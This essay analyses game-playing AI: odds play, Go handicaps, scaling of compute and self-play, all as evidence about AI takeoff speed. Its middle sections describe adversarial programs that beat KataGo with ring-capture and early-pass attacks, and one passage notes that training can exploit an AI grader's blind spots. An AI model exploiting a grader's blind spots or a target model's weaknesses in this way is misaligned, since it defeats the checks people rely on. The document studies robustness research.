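Nakamura and Xiong are elite grandmasters. The Jerusalem players were much weaker, with an average rating of 2,166, and they scored about as well against Leela as they would have against a human rated 2,321 in a normal game. In blitz at the same odds, Leela scored like a player rated 2,909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. That is almost 600 points higher, although Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases. Extra time helps people find the simplifying moves that convert a large advantage into a win.

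Even one extra second a move helps humans against Leela. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela took over 86 percent of the points in the first 300 games against strong opponents. Kaufman then allowed three minutes plus one second a move, and Leela's performance rating fell by more than 100 points. Beating Leela took over 70 moves on average, so the extra second added more than a minute to a three-minute clock. Xiong was still the only player to make a winning score.

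Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2,600 would break even at knight odds, and one rated about 2,400 at rook odds. The best engines are rated roughly 1,000 points above 2,600, although humans and engines are rated on separate lists. Very roughly, then, a 1,000-point rating advantage makes up for a missing knight when the human has time to think.

These scores measure how well a program gets people to make mistakes. Kaufman checked the Jerusalem games with Stockfish and found that everyone who beat Leela at rook odds played with an accuracy of at least 97 percent on the Lichess scale. No program could win from a knight down against a perfect opponent, so the limit for even an ideal odds player depends on the opponent. Leela has probably not reached that limit. Kaufman reported in December 2025 that better search had brought rapid gains at rook odds, even though the network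 was a year old, and he expected odds play to keep improving much faster than normal chess.

Some of Leela's results also depend on whether its opponent is playing for a draw. In the forum thread under Kaufman's account of the Nakamura matches, a player with a Lichess rating of only 2,082 posted three blitz draws against Leela at rook odds. In two of them, the player blocked the position and moved the king back and forth for dozens of moves. The odds versions assume that their opponent is strong enough to score 50 percent, so against weaker players they often accept draws they could have avoided.

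### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the stronger player's first move. Programs once needed this help. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Zen and Crazy Stone beat top-ranked professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

By January 2018, less than two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, programs were giving professionals handicap stones. The International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap* reports that Tencent's program Fine Art won 30 of 34 games against professionals who each started with two stones. It beat Ke Jie in 77 moves, a very short game. That November, the professional Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with two stones. A contributor to *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) points out that Li apparently still gave the program the 7.5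 points of compensation that White receives in an even game, so his advantage was smaller than two stones.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game heavily and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to the Korean journalist 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*. A report on the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin opened that game with a long, well-known sequence that settled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, so KataGo had recovered about 12 of the 17.

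If KataGo were as likely to win a two-stone game as Fine Art was in 2018, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of losing at least two games out of three. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but KataGo is probably no weaker than Fine Art was. Shin had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Fine Art's games took place on an online server, where players usually have much less time than Shin had. Shin was also the best player in the world, and professionals had spent eight years learning from programs.

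A two-stone handicap therefore seems to make a nearly even match between KataGo and the best human when the human has plenty of time. A perfect player might give more stones, but nobody knows how many. In the 2021 discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky said he would not have been shocked to learn that even perfect play could not beat Lee Sedol if Lee received nine stones.

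### Why perfect play cannot be exploited

Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would score against a player than a perfect player would score against another perfect player. Suppose two Go players alternate colours and there are no draws. With perfect play, one colour always wins, so two perfect players would each take half the points. A perfect player wins every game with the winning colour against anyone, so no opponent can take more than half the points from it. A player's exploitability is then

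Exploitability = (best possible opponent's share of the points) − 1/2

It is 0 for a perfect player and 1/2 for a player that some opponent can beat every time.

Researchers can calculate a program's exploitability exactly only in small games, because they would have to find the best possible opponent. In larger games, they train an opponent and see how well it does against the program. The opponent's score sets a minimum for the program's exploitability, since a better opponent might exist.

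KataGo's record against ordinary opponents suggests that it would be hard to exploit, which is why Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs called adversaries against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could query the network but had no access to its internals.

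The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation that KataGo had used. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the repaired version and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The moves that would save the ring are not difficult. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, says that in one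 game, someone who had played for only a few months might have found them.

This adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

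People could copy the adversary's plan because it exploits a general misjudgement by KataGo and doesn't require an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. *Human games* records that he beat the strongest KataGo bot on a public server in 14 games out of 15, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine stones, though a human professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. That win is a sign of how much an ideal opponent could gain against KataGo, which is a different measure from the two stones that KataGo can give Shin.

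### Cycles in playing strength

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. The adversary's 97 percent score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, while the other two results imply a rating far below it.

Theorists already knew that self-play can run into cycles like rock, paper, scissors, where every strategy loses to another. But earlier research had suggested that these cycles matter less as players of real games get stronger, which would make them a small concern for KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. A program that learns by playing itself will usually discover the weaknesses that its own style of play exposes, but it may never meet a position that neither side has any reason to create.

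If half the opponents in a rating pool were copies of the adversary, KataGo's rating would fall sharply even though it played the same way as before.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions that contained these rings. Soon the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games with a slightly different form of the same attack when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

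In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might judge groups of stones by local patterns that fail for large rings.

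The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and figures from *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Best adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, unrepaired | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, unrepaired | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
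| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo faced a different adversary, so the rise from 27 to 56 percent does not mean that further training made KataGo worse. An adversary's win rate shows only how good that attack was, so a low rate may mean that nobody has found a better attack yet.

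All three repairs made attacks harder to some extent. After nine rounds of training against attacks, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train this version, still beat it in 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but in only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. More search helped against most attacks but did not remove the weakness.

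Most of the successful attacks used some kind of ring. To a person, these attacks looked almost alike and were about equally easy to stop, but training KataGo against one kind did not reliably help it stop the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when it searched 512 positions a move.

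The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause and makes self-play training a more likely cause. It also gives some reason to doubt that KataGo's switch to transformers in August 2026 removed the weakness, although the transformer Tseng and colleagues tested was only about as strong as the best humans.

Tseng and colleagues think a full repair may still be possible. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. A faster way to generate varied attacks would let developers train against many more of them. Training against a varied population of opponents might also expose such weaknesses without a separate attacker.

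### Whether these weaknesses matter

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program should not be called superhuman if strong human players can beat it. KataGo is still superhuman by the match-play definition, because it beats the best humans when they play normally. A commenter on *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* suggests instead reporting both the strongest person a program can compete with and the weakest person who can reliably beat it. For most of KataGo's history, the first would be the world champion and the second an amateur expert who had learned one trick.

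There are good reasons to think the trick is weak evidence about progress in general. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo constantly since its release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. Large rings are rare when both players are trying to play well. KataGo also became much stronger over the same years, and its developers could train it against known attacks using a tiny fraction of its games. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. No person is known to have a comparable way of beating a top chess engine from the normal starting position.

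This argument convincingly defends the rating record, since engines did improve at roughly the measured rate against ordinary opponents. It defends the programs' reliability less convincingly, because a weakness that rarely comes up by chance can come up often once an opponent looks for it. Pelrine needed only the adversary's game records to produce ring positions in game after game.

How much such weaknesses matter for takeoff speed depends on how often AI research resembles a contest. An AI system that writes code or designs experiments usually has no opponent steering it towards its worst mistakes, so its average performance should matter most for the speed of the work. One exception is training a new model to earn high marks from an AI grader. Training rewards whatever the grader marks highly, including answers it marks highly by mistake, so training can uncover the grader's blind spots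 much as the adversary found KataGo's.

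## How much playing strength more computing power buys

Searching more positions made KataGo harder to exploit, and it also makes almost any engine stronger against ordinary opponents. Developers can get more computation without new ideas, by spending more money or waiting for faster chips. How much strength the extra computation adds matters for takeoff, because an AI laboratory could add computation in the same way to push a system past human level.

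### Sixty years of chess and Go programs

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions they examined per second. Across 31 programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 Elo points higher. Across 104 Go programs since 1990, the increase was 246 points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar estimate for chess, 200 points, when it planned the hardware to beat Kasparov.

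Go programs improved faster per year than chess programs, apparently because their computing power grew faster. Computing power almost doubled every year in Go, while in chess it grew by 38 percent a year.

Differences in computing power account for 88 percent of the variation in the chess ratings and 49 percent in Go. Software improved over the same decades, so these shares include any software gains that kept pace with computing power, and the chess figure is not the share of progress that faster computers caused. Thompson and colleagues accept that their estimate includes the new algorithms that programmers needed to use faster machines. They argue that computing power is still a real cause, because engineers have tested its effect directly and owners have paid a great deal for it. That is a good reason to believe that computing power helps, but it does not support a share as precise as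 88 percent.

### Training programs to play Hex

An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the software fixed and changing only the amount of computation. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each tested program was from perfect play.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes for different lengths of time, using the self-play method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing about 700 million games between them. The best snapshots matched MoHex, whose rating Jones set to zero.

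On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern. With very little training, the programs played no better than at random. After that, their ratings rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play and stopped. Jones's fitted line for the rising part is

Elo = 510 × log10(*C*) − 430 × *b* − 4,400

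where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and *b* is the width of the board. Setting Elo to zero gives the computation needed for perfect play, which grows about sevenfold each time the board gets one row wider.

On the fitted curve, random play on a 9×9 board is about 1,860 points below perfect play. Closing that gap took roughly 4,000 times as much training compute as the programs needed to start improving. The amount of compute was still small in absolute terms, since the fastest program came close to perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card.

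Ratings rose smoothly, and results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Jones had wondered whether ratings would instead jump at some point, which might have meant that a program had discovered a key idea. Other games might behave differently, though, because Hex has very simple rules.

Jones also varied playing compute on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512 positions searched per move. With each tenfold increase in training compute, the program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the playing compute. This surprised Jones, who had expected that gaining strength would take much less compute during play than during training. A likely explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that could come up.

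A developer pays for training once but pays for playing compute in every game, so heavy training saves money if a program will play many games. If more training can also reduce the compute needed to run other kinds of AI, a laboratory that spends heavily on training will have a system that is cheap to run, and could run many copies of it.

### Other games give lower figures

Neumann and Gros used the same training method for Connect Four and Pentago, and in both games playing strength rose by about 220 Elo points with each tenfold increase in training compute. As in Hex, the gains continued steadily until the programs were close to perfect play. Neumann and Gros do not know why the gain in Hex was more than twice as large. The cause may be a difference between the games, or that Jones made networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros only made them wider.

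They also found that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute by training a large network and stopping long before it has finished improving. If the same rule holds in Go and chess, DeepMind's networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. Nobody has shown that it does, but the finding suggests that even a famous, well-funded project may miss large gains.

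In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the measurements to games without an opponent. They trained programs on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To calculate Elo ratings, they gave every program the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in training compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

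Zheng and colleagues then used this trend to predict the result of a training run 100 times larger than those they had fitted it to. The prediction was about 80 points too high in both games. The trend may have begun to flatten, or they may not have chosen the best settings for the large run. Even so, the Craftax program scored 54 percent of the maximum, compared with a previous record of 20.6 percent.

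More computation can also make a program worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros report that playing strength at checkers and at Oware, an African board game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so the peak was not perfect play. In both games, play often leads to the same few late positions, and the largest networks seem to have learned these at the expense of more important early ones.

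### A comparison with random sampling

A simple model gives a standard for judging these figures. Suppose two players draw random numbers from the same range, one drawing *n* numbers and the other *m*, and the player with the highest number wins. Each of the *n* + *m* numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

Each player's chance of winning follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with strength equal to how many numbers they draw. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent therefore wins two-thirds of the games, and one who draws ten times as many has a lead of 400 Elo points.

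| What grows | Elo per tenfold increase | Expected score after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Hex | 500 | 70% |
| Random numbers drawn | 400 | 67% |
| Computing power, Go programs since 1990 | 246 | 60% |
| Computing power, chess programs 1957–2019 | 242 | 60% |
| Training compute, Starpilot | 241 | 60% |
| Training compute, Craftax | 224 | 60% |
| Training compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% |

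Jones, who credits Christiano with the model, noticed that a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute also wins roughly two-thirds of games. He suggests that a program might have a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, and that the player with the better strategy wins. He adds that the match could be a coincidence. Results from the other games make a coincidence more likely, since most of them are far below 400 Elo. The model also leaves out, among other things, that a chess player cannot play a whole game several times and keep the best result, and that draws reduce the Elo gain in chess.

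The model fits better when a system can make several attempts at a task and submit the best one. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove that making ten times as many independent attempts gains exactly 400 Elo points, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as ties are impossible. They compared this rate with the gains of four AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps) on 14 programming and research problems. Several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in the text they processed. By the end, all four were gaining less than 400 on average, so starting again would have helped more than continuing.

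The best human contestants in long programming contests, by contrast, improved faster as the days went by. But Liu and colleagues studied the top 50 finishers in each contest, which favours people who improved late, and they measured human effort in hours instead of computation.

### Does extra thinking time stop helping?

All the rates in the table are averages over a wide range, and the gain at the top of the range might be much smaller. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke tested this with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. He had it play a copy with half as much computation, then halved the computation again, and continued for 12 halvings. Doubling the computation gained 335 Elo points at the bottom of the range and 14 at the top.

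The results of single matches jump around, so the table groups them in threes.

| Positions examined per move | Elo gained | Equivalent gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 813 | 900 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 314 | 348 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 210 | 233 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 62 | 69 |

The 14-point gain is unreliable because it comes from a match of only 100 games. In a larger match between two nearly equal versions of this engine, reported in *Stockfish 8*, 85 percent of games were draws. At that draw rate, 100 games give a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. The Stockfish project advises playing tens of thousands of games. But noise cannot explain the whole decline in gains, because the four highest doublings gained 35, 28, 20 and 14 points, far less than the lowest ones.

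In a larger test, the gain from each doubling shrank more slowly. For *Doubling of time control*, the tester fastgm had the engine Komodo 9.3 play 3,000 games against itself at each of eight doublings, from 10 seconds per player to about 43 minutes. The first doubling added 144 points and the last added 51.

Draws account for much of the remaining decline. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports results for the engine Gaviota with and without draws. Both results can also be calculated for Stockfish 14 from the scores in *time odds matches*, and for Leela Chess Zero from a 1,000-game match in *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11* by mmt (2020).

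| Engine and doubling | Elo gain, all games | Elo gain, wins and losses only |
|---|---|---|
| Gaviota, from 2,000 positions per move | 194 | 265 |
| Gaviota, from 128,000 positions per move | 124 | 245 |
| Stockfish 14, from 2 seconds | 36 | 249 |
| Stockfish 14, from 4 seconds | 15 | 138 |
| Stockfish 14, from 8 seconds | 24 | 257 |
| Leela, from 15 seconds a game | 49 | 398 |

Gaviota's gain from doubling its time fell by more than a third over this range when draws are included, but by only 8 percent when they are left out. Stockfish 14 is far stronger than Gaviota, yet in two of its three tests it won about four games for each loss with doubled time, much as Gaviota did. So extra computation still gives top engines an advantage, but it decides fewer games.

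Hippke's table does not list draws, so the same correction is impossible for Stockfish 8. Its large gains from doubling the smallest searches may also be specific to that engine. Gaviota gained only about 180 points from doubling a search of 4,000 positions, roughly half as much as Stockfish 8. One likely reason is that Stockfish's developers never tune it for such small searches. Houdini 3 kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at about 1 million.

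Kai Laskos, who had helped analyse the Komodo results, wrote in 2020 in *Doubling of time control* that he would no longer state a general Elo value for doubling an engine's time, because the value depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. Hippke's results are good evidence that an engine with very little computation improves quickly when it gets more, but weak evidence that extra computation stops being useful at the highest playing strengths.

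### Better computers or better software?

Programmers write software for the computers they have, so some software improvements help only on fast machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano proposed two matches to isolate this effect. In one, testers run a modern engine on an old computer and measure how little computation it needs to beat an old engine. In the other, they run the old engine on a modern computer and measure how much computation it needs to catch up with the modern one.

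Christiano used Hippke's data to estimate the result of the first match, comparing Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. A rival team with two decades of software improvements could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on computation. A team with Fritz's software and modern computers could have spent far more than 1,000 times less. At the 1995 standard of play, better hardware mattered considerably more than better software.

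The second match had a very different result. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6.0, a leading engine of the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure. He then compared two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, but good home computers had become only about eight times faster in those years.

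Eight times as much computation gained Stockfish 3 about 189 points. The full gap between the Stockfish versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the project's own matches, which exaggerate the differences. Hardware therefore accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the gain, and software for the rest. Hippke tested only very fast games, so the split could be different in slow ones.

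| Standard of play | Period of software progress | Saving in computation | Time for software to halve the computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion engine of 1995 | About 21 years | 50 times | 3.7 years |
| Stockfish 13 | About 8 years | 32 times | 1.6 years |

Part of this difference may come from the greater effort that people put into chess software after 2013. Much of it probably comes from software that improves play only on a fast computer. For example, a search method that helps only after examining a million positions is no use on a machine that can examine ten thousand.

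The saving at the 1995 standard is probably the better guide to takeoff speed. If AI systems suddenly took over software research, they would have to start with existing computers, much like a 1995 team given modern chess software. The figure of 50 may be too low, because few people have tried to write the best possible engine for a 1995 computer, or too high, because Stockfish's developers tested and tuned their engine with large amounts of modern computation, which a team in 1995 could not have done.

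### Hardware overhang

The same experiments show how long computers can be fast enough for some achievement before the software for it exists, a gap called hardware overhang. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him with 480 special-purpose chess chips. In 2021 he measured the speed of old processors more directly and moved the date to 1997. Engines on ordinary home computers did not reach that level until about 2006, so the overhang was roughly ten years.

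Hippke estimates the compute overhang at 100 to 1,000 times. This is higher than Christiano's estimate of 50 times, probably because Kasparov played better than the champion engine of 1995. Hippke also found that the overhang shrinks on slower machines, where even the best software can do very little.

An overhang could make takeoff more abrupt. Chip factories take years to build, but a laboratory can install better software on all its computers within days. Training also takes far more computation than running the finished system, so the computers that trained the first human-level AI could immediately run many copies of it.

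However, chess probably exaggerates the overhang for AI based on neural networks. Unlike Stockfish 8, Leela needs a large trained network, and Hippke found that it lost more strength on slow machines than Stockfish 8 did. An engineer in 1997 who was given Leela's finished network could have run it, but could not have trained it on the computers of the time. Systems like this can't be trained successfully until the hardware is powerful enough, even if running them afterward takes little computing power.

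### Steady gains from exponential inputs

At the historical chess rate of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, gaining 1,000 points takes about 14,000 times as much computing power, compared with 100 times as much at the Hex rate. Chess engines could improve steadily for decades because computing power grew exponentially over that time. If it had grown by a fixed amount each year, each year's gain from hardware would have been smaller than the last.

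Doubling computing power multiplies a program's Bradley–Terry strength by about 1.5 in chess and 2.4 in Hex. In Hex, strength therefore grows faster than computing power. But on any scale, repeating the same improvement in results requires multiplying computing power again.

A laboratory could still make one large jump by moving a system from 1 percent of its computers to all of them, which would give the system 100 times as much computation. At the chess rate, this would add about 480 rating points, enough to score 94 percent against the earlier version. Gaining another 480 points would require 100 times as many computers as the laboratory owned.

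The game records are therefore evidence against a long, fast takeoff driven by hardware alone, unless AI can multiply the supply of chips very quickly. Software can improve without new chips, but finding improvements takes researchers' time and computation for experiments. Whether AI could keep software improving faster and faster depends on the returns to that research effort.

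## Self-play as a model of self-improvement

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games it played against itself, so each improvement gave it better games to learn from. In this respect it resembles recursive self-improvement on a small scale. But it got better only at playing Go, and people made nearly all the improvements in how it learned.

### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search towards promising moves, and gives the position a value, which estimates who will win. The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues describes a cycle of four steps:

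1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a promising line until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The program chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to each move's share of the simulations, and its values come closer to the results of the games.
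4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

The loop works because search finds better moves than the network picks without it. In DeepMind's final tests, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With search, the same network had a rating of 5,185. Each round of training teaches the network to match the play it produces with search, and adding search to the improved network then produces still stronger play.

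An invented position with three reasonable moves shows how this happens. The search always simulates the move with the highest score, where

Score = average result + probability × √(all simulations so far) / (1 + simulations of this move)

The average result runs from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability and for moves the search has rarely tried. AlphaGo Zero multiplies the bonus by a constant, which is 1 here. Suppose the first 100 simulations have been divided among the moves in proportion to the network's probabilities, and move C, to which the network gave a low probability, has turned out best.

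| Move | Network's probability | Simulations so far | Average result | Score | Simulations out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 117 |
| B | 30% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 78 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1,405 |

The bonus is about 0.1 for each move, so the search next simulates C, which has the highest average. C's bonus then shrinks, so the search occasionally goes back to A and B in case their averages are inaccurate. If the averages stay the same, C ends up with about 88 percent of the simulations.

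Training then moves the network's probabilities from 60, 30 and 10 percent towards 7, 5 and 88. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the network from fitting its data too closely, it does this by reducing

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *v* is the network's value for the position, *z* is the result of the game, *p* is the network's probability for each move and *π* is the move's share of the simulations. In the example, the second part would fall from 2.12 to 0.45 if the network matched the search exactly. One position changes the network only slightly, but the change carries over to similar positions. If the network later gives a move like C 50 percent, the search can examine it from the start and use the simulations it saves to look further ahead.

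After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and took its place if it won more than 55 percent of them. A 55 percent score is a lead of only about 35 Elo points, so the program could climb thousands of points in many small steps. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) also describes the gain from each cycle as small.

### The training curves

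DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from random play twice, first with a small network and then with one about twice as deep. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind then generalised the method into AlphaZero and applied it to chess, shogi and Go.

| Training run | Games | Time | Program it passed | Final match |
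|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, small network | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 36 hours | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, large network | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master, after 21 days | Beat Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
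| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

Elmo was the champion shogi program. The 21-day figure comes from Discover magazine. The large version of AlphaGo Zero finished 327 points above Master on DeepMind's rating scale.

The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play its games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed about 19 years to play the games of the 34-hour Go run. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, estimates that AlphaGo Zero's three-day run contained about 8 years of thinking time, and it would be closer to 12 years if the games averaged 200 moves. Yudkowsky's essay mentions only the 4 TPUs that the finished program played on.

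AlphaGo Zero also needed far more practice than a person does. Someone who played ten games a day would take over 1,300 years to play as many games as it did, 4.9 million. The program learned much less from each game than a human professional does, but it still learned in days, partly because it could play about a thousand games at once.

### Why the gains shrink

All these runs improved fastest at the beginning. The small AlphaGo Zero went from random play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in a day and a half. The large one took three weeks to surpass Master, then gained roughly 330 Elo points in its last 19 days. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after 4 of its 9 hours of chess training and finished only 100 points ahead, although draws make that gap smaller.

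A curve plotted against time would bend this way even if nothing were obstructing progress. In Jones's experiments with Hex, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 points, so each gain took longer than the last. At that rate, going from 21 to 40 days of training would add about 140 points. AlphaGo Zero gained more than twice as much, so it had probably not reached its limit when DeepMind stopped the run. Self-play ratings tend to exaggerate such gains, but KataGo's later progress also shows that Go programs could still improve a lot.

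The loop can't improve a network that already plays perfectly, because search can't find a better move than the network's choice. Neumann and Gros found that their largest Connect Four networks came close to perfect play. In larger games, the gains can run out much earlier.

One cause is a search that is too short to correct the network. With 10 simulations instead of 1,600, the search in the example might try A six times, B three times and C once. The network would then learn to repeat its own probabilities. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, explains that short searches usually stay close to the network's proposals. Even a long search can miss a good move if the network's first evaluation of it is bad enough. KataGo therefore makes the search try such moves a minimum number of times, and leaves most of these extra trials out of the training data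 if the moves turn out to be bad.

A network can also be too small to learn what the search finds. Even after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search than with it. Larger networks learn more from the same number of games, as Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago, but a person has to choose the network's size.

Self-play can even make a network worse at part of a game. Neumann and Gros's largest Oware network first improved at judging early positions and then got worse, while it kept improving at late positions, where even a simple search could find the best moves.

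### What people had to change

Self-play and recursive self-improvement both use a system's output to improve the system. As AlphaGo Zero played better, it produced better games to learn from. During a run, though, its learning algorithm, network design and hardware stayed the same. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to improve these too, so that it learns faster as it becomes more capable. AlphaGo Zero's gains slowed as it got stronger.

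Some of the biggest improvements came from changes to the network's design. Silver and colleagues compared old and new designs by training them on the same set of games. A "residual" network, which lets information skip over some of its layers, added over 600 Elo points. Using a single network to choose moves and judge positions, instead of two separate ones, added about another 600. Together, these changes were worth about as much as the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master. Researchers borrowed the residual design from image recognition, and AlphaGo Zero could not have discovered it by playing more Go.

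Wu's KataGo improved learning efficiency even more. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of the AlphaGo Zero method, took about 74 years of graphics-card time, spread over 2,000 cards. KataGo surpassed it with 1.4 years, about a fiftieth as much. Much of this reduction came from changes that could also help in other games. KataGo ran a long search on a quarter of its turns and a much shorter one on the rest, because its network needed long searches to learn good moves but many finished games to learn who was winning. It also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board. After a loss, AlphaGo Zero's network learned only that it had lost, while KataGo's also learned which areas it had misjudged.

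Programmers are still making changes of this kind. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tests ways to decide when to stop a search, which old positions to learn from again and where to start training games. It notes that the best way to divide computation in Go may not be the best in chess, so a change that works in one game may need more human work before it helps in another.

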